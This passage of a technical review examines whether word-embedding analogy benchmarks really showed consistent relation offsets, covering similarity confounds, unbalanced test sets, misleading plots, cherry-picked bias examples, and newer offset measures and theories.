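| 0 to 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 12.1 | 1.9 |
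| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 29.7 | 27.2 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2 | 57.8 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5 | 83.5 |

Counting any of the program's top five answers as correct hardly helps with the least similar pairs, raising GloVe's accuracy only to 4.0%. Two alternatives to the offset method show the same pattern. With GloVe, 3CosMul's accuracy rose from 1.4% on the least similar pairs to 81.3% on the most similar, and the method that learns a relation from many example pairs went from 1.8% to 88.5%.

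The table shows a correlation between similarity and accuracy, but similarity isn't the only thing that changes from row to row. Different forms of the same word tend to be similar, so inflections are probably more common in the lower rows. Inflections also have the most parallel offsets, so some of the rise in accuracy could come from the offsets rather than from similarity.

In a small experiment in the same paper, Rogers and colleagues kept the similarity between "marry" and "remarry" fixed while changing the example pair. They asked for the word that completes marry : ? and used ten different pairs, such as tell : retell and apply : reapply. Only apply : reapply produced "remarry". The other nine produced "marries", "marrying", "eloped", "betrothed" or "fiancée". So the choice of offset can decide the answer, and the offsets for "re-" aren't consistent enough to give the same one. However,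 the experiment covered only one target word, and all the wrong answers were closely related to "marry".

### Scoring direction alone

If similarity distorts the score, one could try to remove it and compare only the directions of the offsets. Levy and Goldberg tested a method that picks the word x with the highest

cos(x − b, a\* − a)

This method ignores how far x is from b. With Skip-gram vectors, it had the following effect on accuracy, in percent.

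| Test | Offset method | Direction alone |
|---|---|---|
| Google set | 62.70 | 14.51 |
| 8,000 grammar questions | 53.98 | 9.26 |
| SemEval 2012 | 38.49 | 44.77 |

Drozd and colleagues later found the same collapse with other vectors. On the Google set, GloVe's score fell from 79.6% to 33.5% and Skip-gram's from 75.1% to 28.6%. On the BATS inflections, Skip-gram's score fell from 61.0% to 14.9%.

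The format of SemEval 2012 helps explain why it is the exception. A program ranks a given list of word pairs by how well they fit a relation, so the words in each pair are already related. In the other two tests, any word in the vocabulary can be the answer. Levy and Goldberg point out that for man : woman :: king : ?, direction alone is likely to find feminine words, but not necessarily royal ones.

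Even 14.51% is far above chance when there are about 190,000 words to choose from, so direction carries some information about the relation. But most of the high scores on the Google set depended on combining direction with similarity, and researchers could not separate the two using the single accuracy figure.

### Related words should be similar

A defender of the test can reply that similarity belongs in the score. Fournier and colleagues accept this point, which they credit to Levy and Goldberg. If the main difference between Paris and France is a capital-of direction, the two vectors should otherwise be similar, so similarity within a pair is relevant to the claim.

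A program that learns from contexts will give "dog" and "dogs" similar vectors because the words appear in similar contexts, whether or not the difference between them resembles the difference between "banana" and "bananas". The direction claim predicts this similarity, but so does the simpler explanation that related words are close together, so similarity can't be evidence for the first over the second. The margin by which the analogy method beats a similarity baseline can be evidence for the direction claim.

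*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) also gives newer evidence that offsets contain information that similarity lacks. It used GloVe vectors to test which rule best predicted the answers that people and six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave to 846 open-ended analogy questions. Even so, ranking words by similarity to b, as ONLY-B does, placed the answers higher on average than the offset method did. For people's answers, the gap was about 27,000 places in a vocabulary of 2.2 million.

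That average gives a lot of weight to a few bad misses, since 1% of people's answers accounted for half of the offset method's mean rank. Up to 33rd place in the list, the offset method captured more of people's answers than similarity did.

Liu and colleagues then asked people to rate how closely the relation in the second pair of each analogy matched the relation in the first. When a language model's answers had more parallel offsets than people's answers to the same question, they tended to get better ratings (a standardized coefficient of 0.205). Answers more similar to b tended to get slightly worse ratings (−0.097). The researchers suggest that similarity predicts which answers people give because most strong analogies involve both a shared relation and similar words, and because a word close to b is a good fallback when the relation is unclear.

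The ratings support the idea that parallel offsets reflect something about relations beyond word similarity, but the correlation between the ratings and how parallel the offsets were was weak, at 0.19. The ratings also measure how convincing people find an analogy, which an embedding could predict to some extent without having one consistent direction for each relation.

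## How did the choice of relations and examples flatter the result?

The Google set covers 14 relations, and embeddings do far better on some than on others. The overall score therefore depends on which relations Mikolov and his co-workers chose and how many questions they included for each. Researchers also chose which plots and example analogies to publish, often in ways that favored their results.

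### A quarter of the questions on one relation

The team built each question from two word pairs, so the number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of pairs. For example, 23 pairs of common capitals and countries give 23 × 22 = 506 questions, and 37 plural pairs give 37 × 36 = 1,332.

The set also has separate categories for common capitals and all capitals. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) point out in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* that both test the same relation and together make up about 57% of the semantic questions. That is 26% of the whole set.

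Gladkova and her co-authors found only one earlier study, by Levy and Goldberg, that gave results for each category. It compared Skip-gram vectors with count vectors, in which each number records how strongly a word is associated with a particular neighboring word. The table shows some of its accuracies with 3CosMul, in percent, but the averages over relations use all 14.

| Relation | Questions | Skip-gram | Count vectors |
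|---|---|---|---|
| Common capital cities | 506 | 90.51 | 99.41 |
| All capital cities | 4,524 | 77.61 | 92.73 |
| Plural nouns | 1,332 | 72.15 | 76.05 |
| Past tense | 1,560 | 65.83 | 48.85 |
| Adjective to adverb | 992 | 24.29 | 14.01 |
| Currencies | 866 | 14.55 | 10.53 |
| *Average over questions* | | 66.72 | 68.24 |
| *Average over relations* | | 63.0 | 60.6 |

If relation r has n_r questions and accuracy p_r, the two averages are

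average over questions = Σ n_r p_r / Σ n_r

average over relations = Σ p_r / 14

Researchers usually report the average over questions, which gives a relation with 4,524 questions about nine times the weight of one with 506. In this study, count vectors have the higher average over questions because they do very well on capitals, but Skip-gram has the higher average when each relation counts equally.

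Drozd and colleagues reported both averages for the offset method. GloVe scored 79.6% over questions but 67.8% over relations, and Skip-gram scored 75.1% and 66.6%, so GloVe's lead shrank from 4.5 points to 1.2. The two averages were only three points apart for the Google News vectors that Nissim and colleagues tested.

Averaging over relations corrects for the number of questions but still counts capitals twice. It also hides how much accuracy varies between relations. For GloVe the standard deviation was 26 points, so 67.8% is a poor guide to its accuracy on any particular relation.

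### A balanced test set

Gladkova and her co-authors built BATS to cover more kinds of relation evenly. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, divided equally among four types: inflections (grammatical forms of the same word), derivations (new words formed with prefixes and suffixes), encyclopedic relations (facts about the world), and lexicographic relations (relations of meaning, such as synonyms, opposites, and parts and wholes). The Google set has no lexicographic relations.

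They also tried to remove some sources of unfair difficulty. A pair like walk : walks is ambiguous because both words can be nouns or verbs, so for inflections and derivations they left out words that WordNet, a standard dictionary database, lists under more than one part of speech. They then took the 50 most frequent remaining pairs. BATS also accepts more than one answer where several are reasonable, such as "mammal" and "canine" as broader terms for "dog".

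Gladkova and colleagues trained a GloVe model that scored 80.4% on the Google set but only 28.5% on BATS. An embedding they made by compressing word counts, with the same vector length and context window, scored 49.9% on the Google set and 15.9% on BATS.

The next table shows the offset method's percentage accuracy by type. The first two columns of scores come from Drozd and colleagues, who trained their own vectors, and the last two from Mahajan and colleagues, who used existing models.

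| Type | Example | GloVe (Drozd) | Skip-gram (Drozd) | GloVe (Mahajan) | ada-002 (Mahajan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | student : students | 59.9 | 61.0 | 72.0 | 76.1 |
| Derivations | create : recreate | 10.2 | 11.2 | 35.1 | 67.7 |
| Encyclopedic | Athens : Greece | 31.5 | 26.5 | 26.2 | 11.5 |
| Lexicographic | sofa : couch | 10.9 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 9.7 |

Mahajan and colleagues searched about 60,000 words for GloVe, while the earlier study searched about 300,000, and this probably explains part of the difference between the two GloVe columns. In their results, ada-002 did much better than GloVe on derivations and worse on encyclopedic relations. It may have done better on derivations because newer models split words into pieces, so "recreate" may share a piece with "create". Derivations were therefore hard for the embeddings of 2016 but not for embeddings in general, while lexicographic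 relations remained hard for every model compared.

Gladkova and colleagues were unsure why lexicographic relations were so difficult, especially since BATS often accepts several answers. Part of the explanation for synonyms is that the relation is symmetric. The offset from "sofa" to "couch" is the exact reverse of the offset from "couch" to "sofa", so no single direction can fit both. The low score on synonyms may therefore reflect the kind of relation a direction can represent more than the quality of the embedding.

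Scores also varied widely within each type of relation. On encyclopedic relations, the best embedding that Gladkova and colleagues made from word counts scored 77% on capitals, 28% on countries and their languages, 2% on animals and their young, and 0% on animals and their shelters. The average over all ten was about 20%, or 13% without capitals. Capitals, the relation with the most questions in the Google set, was by far the easiest of the ten.

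Only part of the drop on BATS is evidence against the embeddings. Some of the derivations involve rare words, although derivations with more common words were just as hard. As described earlier, excluding the question's own words also removes the correct answer to some BATS questions.

### A newer measurement by relation type

*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) seems to confirm the contrast between types of relation, but its method can't support much of a conclusion. The researchers extended BATS to 100 pairs per relation. For each relation, they joined the two word vectors in each pair end to end and looked for a matrix that sends every related pair to zero and every unrelated pair to a vector of length at least one. The error measures how far the related pairs end up from zero. It was 0 for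 inflections and derivations in GloVe and two neural language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. It averaged 0.45 to 0.47 for encyclopedic relations and 0.81 to 0.92 for lexicographic ones.

They measured this error on the same pairs they had used to find the matrix. A joined pair of GloVe vectors has 600 numbers, while the derivations had only about 125 related pairs on average. With so many numbers to adjust and so few pairs, a suitable matrix almost always exists for a one-to-one list, even one paired at random.

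Relations in which words have several partners are at a disadvantage for a similar reason. Suppose the list of things and colors includes banana : yellow, banana : green and grass : green, but not grass : yellow. In joined vectors,

(grass, yellow) = (grass, green) − (banana, green) + (banana, yellow)

Any matrix that sends the three listed pairs to zero must also send grass : yellow to zero, which the method doesn't allow, so the error is above zero whatever the vectors are. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues found higher errors for relations with many partners per word, so the contrast between types may come largely from the word lists.

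### What the easier test can still support

BATS is a harder test than the Google set, but that doesn't make the Google set invalid. The 80.4% is still a correct measurement, though only of how often the offset method solved the Google questions under the usual exclusion.

But researchers used the score to support a claim about relations between words in general. Gladkova and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a model good at analogies needs to show which types of relation it can handle. Subject to the problems with similarity and exclusion, the Google set can support a claim about inflections and capitals, but not one about encyclopedic relations as a group or about synonyms, which it doesn't test.

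BATS doesn't give the true accuracy for relations in general either. No one has a complete list of relations to sample from, and the test's makers chose to give its four types equal weight. Drozd and colleagues' GloVe vectors would score about 46% on a test split equally between inflections and encyclopedic relations, but about 11% on one split equally between derivations and lexicographic relations. Rogers and colleagues conclude that analogy scores show how far an embedding happens to favor the relations the test's makers picked.

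Analogies written to test people can be harder still. *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) describes an earlier comparison in which the best accuracy was 96.6% on the Google set, 81.2% on BATS and below 60% on the analogies written for people. That comparison used different models and a different set-up from those of Gladkova and colleagues, so only the order of the scores is informative here.

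Low BATS scores show that the offset method's success on the Google set doesn't extend to most of the relations in BATS. An embedding may still encode a relation on which the offset method scores poorly, since other methods recover some relations that the offset misses.

### Plots that make lines look parallel

Schluter argues that a kind of plot often included in papers on embeddings can be misleading. These plots drew lines between related words, such as countries and their capitals. The lines looked roughly parallel, which readers could take as direct evidence of a consistent offset.

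Researchers usually plot word vectors using principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces each vector to two numbers. PCA finds the two perpendicular directions along which the points are most spread out and keeps only each point's position along them. If a researcher applies PCA to the whole vocabulary, the plot will show a relation only by chance, because the line between two related words might be almost perpendicular to the page.

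Applying it only to countries and capitals creates the opposite problem. Embeddings tend to put countries in one cluster and capitals in another, so the direction of greatest spread probably runs from one cluster to the other. A line from any country to any capital then follows roughly the same direction.

Suppose a two-dimensional plot puts every country at horizontal position 0 and every capital at 10, with heights between −1 and 1. A line from any country to any capital rises or falls by at most 2 units over 10, so it tilts by at most about 11 degrees. The lines from France to Tokyo and from Japan to Paris would look about as parallel as those for the correct pairs. The plot also wouldn't show how the offsets differ in the hundreds of other dimensions.

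Schluter goes a little too far in writing that PCA will give the desired evidence unless there is "absolutely no clustering" of similar words. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017) plotted each of the 79 relations in SemEval 2012 separately. The lines were almost perfectly aligned for pairs like farmer : tractor, but many other relations showed no clear pattern. So a plot can be evidence against a relation. The farmer : tractor result is weaker evidence, because people and tools are the sort of groups that would form two clusters. A paper that printed only that plot would give a very misleading picture of the other 78 relations.

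A plot of correct pairs has to be compared with the same plot of shuffled pairs to show how much of the pattern depends on matching the words correctly. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) made a numerical comparison of this kind on word co-occurrence counts. Correct BATS analogies had much higher cosine similarities than shuffled analogies or random sets of words, so the pairing matters to some degree.

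### Published analogies from far down the list

Selecting single examples was a particular problem in research on social bias. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues, *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, which appeared in three versions with different examples. The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed some of these examples in a speech at its 2019 conference.

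In the first version of their paper, Manzini and colleagues meant to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to what?" but accidentally asked "caucasian is to criminal as black is to what?" They found "police" among the top answers and reported "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police" in the title. The embedding had returned the opposite, "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". Nissim and colleagues confirmed the mistake with them.

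If a search finds examples of the expected bias even when the query is backwards, those examples are poor evidence that the embedding has that bias. Reading further down the list of answers makes such examples easier to find. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of looking biased in the expected way, the chance that at least one of the top ten does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Manzini and colleagues corrected the query in the later versions. Nissim and colleagues then reran the published examples on the same five sets of vectors and recorded the average position of each published answer. These are some of the results with the offset method.

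| Version | Query | Published answer | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | jew : liberal :: christian : ? | conservative | 2.0 |
| 2 | muslim : regressive :: christian : ? | conservative | 9.2 |
| 3 | asian : laborer :: black : ? | landowner | 3.0 |
| 3 | caucasian : hillbilly :: asian : ? | suburban | 60.6 |
| 3 | black : homeless :: caucasian : ? | servicemen | 211.6 |
| 3 | christian : familial :: muslim : ? | warzone | 7,172 |

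Nissim and colleagues allowed the question's own words as answers in these runs, so an answer ranked second would often rank first under the usual rule, which excludes them. Under that rule, three of the six examples in the second version were top answers, and the other three came from further down the top ten.

The very low positions in the third version may mean that Manzini and colleagues picked striking words from far down the list, or that they used a method or setting the paper doesn't describe. Either way, a reader who sees only the published word can't tell how strongly the embedding supports it. Nissim and colleagues tried three methods and couldn't reasonably reproduce four of the six examples with any of them. They recommend that anyone who reports a lower-ranked answer also print all the answers above it.

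### Settings that change the answer

Researchers also choose the settings for training and querying an embedding. Gladkova and colleagues varied the context window of their count-based embedding and tested it on BATS. Widening the window from two words to four raised accuracy on capitals from 69% to 79%, but lowered accuracy on the nationalities of famous people from 19% to 3%. A researcher who tunes the window for the best overall score will therefore favor whichever relations have the most questions. Drozd and colleagues decided against such tuning for that reason.

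With factual questions, a researcher can tune the settings on some questions and report the score on others. A query like man : doctor :: woman : ? has no agreed right answer to tune against. As described earlier, the answer that the formula from Bolukbasi and colleagues gives to this query depends on the vocabulary limit. Bolukbasi and colleagues also chose to limit the distance between the two words in a pair to 1. For vectors of length one, this distance corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is smaller than the angle normally found between two random vectors.

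Nissim and colleagues ran the doctor query with seven vocabulary sizes and five distances. The table gives the answers for four of the sizes.

| Greatest distance | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
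| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

The 35 combinations produced six different answers from the same vectors. With a vocabulary of 10,000 or 50,000 words, changing the distance from 0.8 to 0.9 switches the answer between "nurse", which looks like a stereotype, and "doctors", which doesn't. Choosing a distance of 1 has a geometric rationale, but Nissim and colleagues found no stated reason for limiting the vocabulary to 50,000 words.

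## Did the claim about embeddings fail, or only the test?

The test failed more badly than the claim. Better measurements show that embeddings have a weak shared direction for inflections such as "dog" to "dogs". The evidence for a shared direction is slight, on average, for encyclopedic relations such as capitals, and for synonyms and opposites. The offset method also missed some relations that embeddings contain.

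### Relations the offset method missed

Drozd and colleagues recovered some of these relations with LRCos, their method that learns a relation from many example pairs. It starts from a list of known pairs, such as Japan : Tokyo and China : Beijing. From this list it trains a logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of a vector's numbers into a probability. The capitals are the positive examples, and the countries plus some random words are the negative ones. LRCos then gives every word x in the vocabulary the score

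P(x belongs to the target class) · cos(x, b)

and returns the highest. On BATS, Drozd and colleagues held out two pairs of each relation at a time and trained on the other 48.

Because the offset method uses only one pair, a fairer comparison is with 3CosAvg, which adds the average offset of all the training pairs to b. These are the accuracies for Skip-gram on BATS, in percent.

| Type | One offset | Average offset | LRCos |
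|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 61.0 | 69.8 | 87.2 |
| Derivations | 11.2 | 15.2 | 45.6 |
| Encyclopedic | 26.5 | 34.6 | 43.6 |
| Lexicographic | 9.1 | 9.6 | 15.4 |

Averaging helps because single words have peculiarities. "Queen" is also the name of a band, so its vector differs from that of "king" in more than gender. But averaging added only 4 points on derivations, while LRCos added 34. The Skip-gram vectors evidently contained much more information about prefixes and suffixes than the offset method could recover. The gain was smaller with GloVe, from 10.2% to 17.0%. It was also small for lexicographic relations, probably because the synonyms in BATS include several parts of speech and don't form a class a classifier could learn.

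LRCos shows that the information is present, but it doesn't show that the embedding stores it as an offset. Its classifier never uses the matching between the words. If someone shuffled the training list so that Japan went with Beijing and China with Tokyo, the classifier would get exactly the same positive and negative examples. The same is true of the average offset, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

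(1/n) Σ (a\*ᵢ − aᵢ) = (1/n) Σ a\*ᵢ − (1/n) Σ aᵢ

Both methods depend on the correct pairing only through the similarity between b and b\*. An embedding could do well on both if it put all capitals in one region, with each capital a little closer to its own country than to other countries. Testing the direction claim requires a measure that changes when the pairs are shuffled.

### Measuring the offsets themselves

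Fournier and colleagues proposed two measures that don't involve searching for an answer. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of a relation. With each offset scaled to length one and written oᵢ, and with N pairs,

OCS = (1 / (N(N − 1))) Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} oᵢ · oⱼ

The measure is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if they share no direction. However, as with the plots of countries and capitals, two separate clusters of words can produce roughly parallel offsets even when the words are paired incorrectly.

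The pairing consistency score (PCS) corrects for this in four steps:

1. Compute the cosine between every two offsets of the correctly matched pairs.
2. Keep the first words in place, shuffle the second words so that no pair is correct, and compute the same cosines again.
3. Find the probability that a cosine drawn at random from the correct set is higher than one drawn from the shuffled set. (This is the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a number separates two groups.)
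4. Repeat with 50 different shuffles and average the results.

A score of 1 means that the correct offsets are always more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 0.5 means that correct matching makes no difference.

Fournier and colleagues also applied both measures to word lists with no relation to find. They made some lists by shuffling the pairs within a relation. They made others by matching the first words of one relation with the second words of another, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs, or by replacing the second words with random ones. The table gives the results for the Google News vectors.

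| | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Offset concentration* | | | | |
| Correct pairs | .295 | .156 | .198 | .031 |
| Shuffled within a relation | .111 | .088 | .170 | .015 |
| Mismatched, same type | .147 | .120 | .260 | .093 |
| Mismatched, different types | .175 | .173 | .223 | .134 |
| Random second words | .063 | .060 | .137 | .059 |
| *Pairing consistency* | | | | |
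| Correct pairs | .851 | .679 | .559 | .539 |

Pairing consistency was between .499 and .501 for every list without a relation, so that measure works as its designers intended. Concentration does not, because correct encyclopedic pairs scored .198 while mismatched encyclopedic lists, which have no relation, scored .260. A researcher who saw only the .198 might take it as evidence of a weak capital-of direction.

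The mismatched lists may exaggerate the problem, since Fournier and colleagues suspect that mismatched groups of words lie further apart, which would make the offsets between them more parallel. Shuffling within a relation is the closer control because it keeps the same two groups. Compared with these shuffled pairs, correct matching adds .184 to the concentration for inflections but only .028 for encyclopedic relations. Pairing consistency, which is how often a correct cosine beats a shuffled one, is also higher for inflections (85%) than for encyclopedic relations (56%). The 56% is an average over ten relations, so some of them may score higher.

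Fournier and colleagues found higher pairing consistency scores for relations whose paired words were more similar. This makes sense because a shuffled offset such as dog → bananas includes the difference between animals and fruit, which hides whatever the offsets share. But similarity alone shouldn't raise the score much, because if the offsets had no common component, there would be little for the shuffling to hide.

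A concentration of .295 also understates how useful a direction can be. Fournier and colleagues show that the average cosine between a relation's offsets and their mean direction is

√(1/N + ((N − 1)/N) · OCS)

With 50 pairs and a concentration of .295, this comes to .56, so the mean direction describes a typical offset much better than another single offset does. The formula still gives .14 when the offsets have nothing in common, because each offset contributes to the mean, and a researcher who compares offsets with their own average needs to allow for that.

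### How far "collapse" is the right word

Fournier and colleagues compared six embeddings by accuracy with the usual exclusion and by pairing consistency. For the language models BERT and GPT-2, they used the fixed vectors each model assigns to words before processing a text.

| Embedding | Accuracy, inflections (%) | Consistency, inflections | Accuracy, encyclopedic (%) | Consistency, encyclopedic |
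|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 68.6 | .851 | 19.8 | .559 |
| GloVe | 64.5 | .860 | 28.1 | .623 |
| BERT | 56.8 | .821 | 4.1 | .569 |
| dict2vec | 50.3 | .700 | 16.2 | .628 |
| Numberbatch | 36.0 | .924 | 5.6 | .674 |
| GPT-2 | 11.9 | .651 | 1.4 | .513 |

Numberbatch ranks fifth on inflections by accuracy but first by consistency, so the analogy score failed even as a way to find the embedding with the most regular offsets. Numberbatch combines text with ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge, so its directions don't come from text alone.

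"Collapse" fairly describes what happened to the benchmark and to the textbook equation in which king − man + woman lands nearest to queen, but it is too strong for the claim about inflections. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, describe offsets as closer to right angles than to parallel, but more parallel than chance. This claim is much weaker than the one in the 2013 papers, but better supported. Most of the apparent evidence for encyclopedic relations did disappear.

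### Why text might produce parallel offsets

A theory of where the directions come from would make the weaker claim more credible. Most theories start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Skip-gram and GloVe vectors are, roughly, a compressed table of such values. Now suppose that for every context word c,

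P(c | king) / P(c | queen) = P(c | man) / P(c | woman)

Taking logarithms gives

PMI(king, c) − PMI(queen, c) = PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c)

The four rows of the table then form an exact parallelogram, which linear compression preserves. The hard part is justifying the assumption about the ratios.

Critics have objected to each of the earlier attempts. A 2016 proof by Arora and colleagues requires word vectors to spread evenly in all directions. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues point out in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) that the main patterns in the PMI table would then all be equally strong, but in Wikipedia their strengths vary widely. A 2019 proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues requires the four words of an analogy to lie in one plane. Fournier and Dunbar think this is unlikely because the offsets are so far from parallel.

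Allen and Hospedales argued for another explanation in 2019, that the analogy works when "king" and "woman" together paraphrase "man" and "queen" together, meaning that the same words tend to appear around both combinations. Fournier and Dunbar tested this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word combinations needed for BATS occurred together within five words, yet embeddings trained on that text with the same window did about as well on BATS as expected.

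For the combinations that did occur, they ranked all 100 million possible pairs of common words by how closely they paraphrased the first half of the analogy. The correct pair should have come near the top, but its average rank ranged from about 700,000 to 52 million, depending on the relation. Counts of three words together are very sparse in a corpus of this size, so some true paraphrases may have scored poorly by chance. But the embeddings had learned from the same sparse text, so the paraphrases can't easily explain the embeddings' success on analogies.

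Korchinski and colleagues instead treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and feminine, and assume that each attribute affects a word's contexts independently. The ratio inside the PMI is then a product with one factor per attribute. In an invented example, the factor for "royal" is 1.5 when two words agree on it and 0.5 when they differ, and the factor for "feminine" is likewise 1.2 or 0.8. These are the values for the context word "actress", which is feminine and not royal.

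| Word | Royal factor | Gender factor | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.92 |
| queen | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| man | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| woman | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.59 |

The step from king to queen adds 0.2 to the ratio and the step from man to woman adds 0.6, so the ratios don't form a parallelogram. But both steps add 0.41 to the PMI, the logarithm of the ratio, because the logarithm turns the product into a sum and the royal factor cancels. Korchinski and colleagues prove that with d attributes the PMI table has at most d + 1 independent patterns, so a small embedding can represent it exactly, with perfect analogies. On Wikipedia, too, embeddings built from the logarithm scored higher on the Google analogy questions than those built from the raw ratio.

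The model also explains a puzzling result from 2020. Chiang and colleagues removed the text where the two words of a pair, such as king and queen, occurred together, and the analogies still worked. With eight attributes, the model has 256 possible words and a table of 65,536 cells. Each word has one partner that differs from it only in gender, so deleting all those pairs changes 256 cells, or 0.4% of the table. The model learns the difference between king and queen from how each occurs with all the other words. When Korchinski and colleagues blanked out the matching cells in a Wikipedia table for 10,000 words, accuracy barely fell.

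The model shows how parallel offsets could arise, but it assumes that attributes are independent and doesn't test whether they are. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several meanings, such as "bank", don't fit the model, and that some attributes are nested inside others. Without noise, the model predicts perfectly parallel offsets, so it can't alone explain an average cosine of .295. It fits the poor results on synonyms, since two exact synonyms would have the same attributes and the offset between them would be noise.

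Two 2026 papers extend this kind of theory. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* replaces yes-or-no attributes with continuous quantities and derives that a linear formula can read such a quantity off the vectors. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* starts from the finding that words co-occur less the further apart they are in a tree of categories.

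### Relations that don't fit a single offset

Even an embedding with perfectly regular offsets couldn't fully match how people judge relations. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how similar the relations in two word pairs were. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, but people's ratings depended on which pair came first. The average rating was 4.76 when angry : smile came before exhausted : run, and 2.36 in the opposite order. Of 500 comparisons, 75 differed significantly between the two orders, where chance would produce about 25.

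Peterson and colleagues also tested the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from x to z can't exceed the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. They assumed that similarity s falls off exponentially with distance, which turns the rule into

s(x, z) ≥ s(x, y) · s(y, z)

If word pairs A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a similarity of at least 0.64. People thought that nurse : patient went well with mother : baby, and mother : baby with frog : tadpole, but not nurse : patient with frog : tadpole. Their ratings clearly broke the rule in 9 of 12 such sets. The researchers had designed the sets to break it, so this doesn't show how common the problem is.

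A mother is a baby's parent and also cares for it, and people use whichever relation suits the comparison. A single offset per pair is the same in every comparison, so it can't capture this. These results count against the parallelogram as a theory of how people understand analogies, but not against the narrower claim that plural nouns differ from singular ones in a roughly constant direction.

In research on gender bias, a direction exists but doesn't contain all the relevant information. Methods for removing bias from embeddings typically defined it by a gender direction and reduced the words' components along that direction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that two such methods substantially reduced bias by their own definition, but that gender information could still be recovered from the distances between supposedly neutral words. So analogies such as man : doctor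 :: woman : nurse are poor evidence of bias, but the same vectors contain better evidence of it.

### The same claim about language models

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the strong version. Some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, and one kind of recurrent network represents a word's position in a sequence by the size of a vector rather than its direction.

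The weak version has the opposite problem, because no counterexample can refute it. Its defenders can always reply that the feature in question wasn't one of the "some". Once the model, the place, the feature and the data are fixed, as Lee and colleagues require, the claim can be stated exactly. For inputs x with activations h(x), a feature f is linearly represented if there are a matrix W and a vector c such that

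average loss of (W h(x) + c) as a prediction of f(x) ≤ ε

where ε is an error tolerance fixed in advance. This can be false, which is an improvement, but researchers still need a baseline or null model to interpret the result.

The formula is also about reading a feature off the activations, which is different from adding an offset. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. One is that related activations differ by a constant vector, as in word analogies. Another is that a weighted sum of the activations reveals a property, and a third is that activations are sums of feature directions. Evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others. For example, LRCos uses a linear classifier, so it supports the claim about weighted sums but leaves the claim about constant offsets open.

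Yao and colleagues also point out that changing the coordinates used to describe the activations can change cosines, but not whether two offsets are equal. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but stretching the first axis tenfold turns them into (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. This dependence on coordinates may partly explain why Feucht and colleagues' analogy accuracy on Llama-2-7b rose so much when they transformed the activations first. It also means that pairing consistency depends on the coordinates in which it is measured.

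Missing baselines are a problem here too. Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that the directions for unrelated concepts, such as gender and language, were at right angles under a suitable measure of angle, and took this as support for their theory. But Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that random directions are also nearly at right angles when there are many dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions typically differs from zero by about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7b. Near-zero cosines are therefore expected even between directions that have no meaning.

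Park and colleagues also predicted a right angle between the vector for a broad concept, such as "animal", and the step from it to a narrower one, such as "mammal". *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested this prediction on mathematical concepts in two language models, using a version of Park and colleagues' own method. The cosine should have been 0. It was between −0.67 and −0.68 for true parent concepts and −0.70 for random ones. For two vectors u and v of equal length with cosine ρ,

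cos(u, v − u) = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is −0.71 when ρ is 0. The vectors for a concept and its parent were thus almost as unrelated as those for two random concepts. This is a result for one field and two models, but unlike a bare cosine it includes the comparison that gives the number a meaning.

Other evidence suggests that language models have linear structure for some facts and not others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they estimated a formula, W s + c, that maps the model's activations for the subject, s, to its activations for the answer. They used the formula to edit the subject's activations, for example to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar, and counted how often the edits worked.

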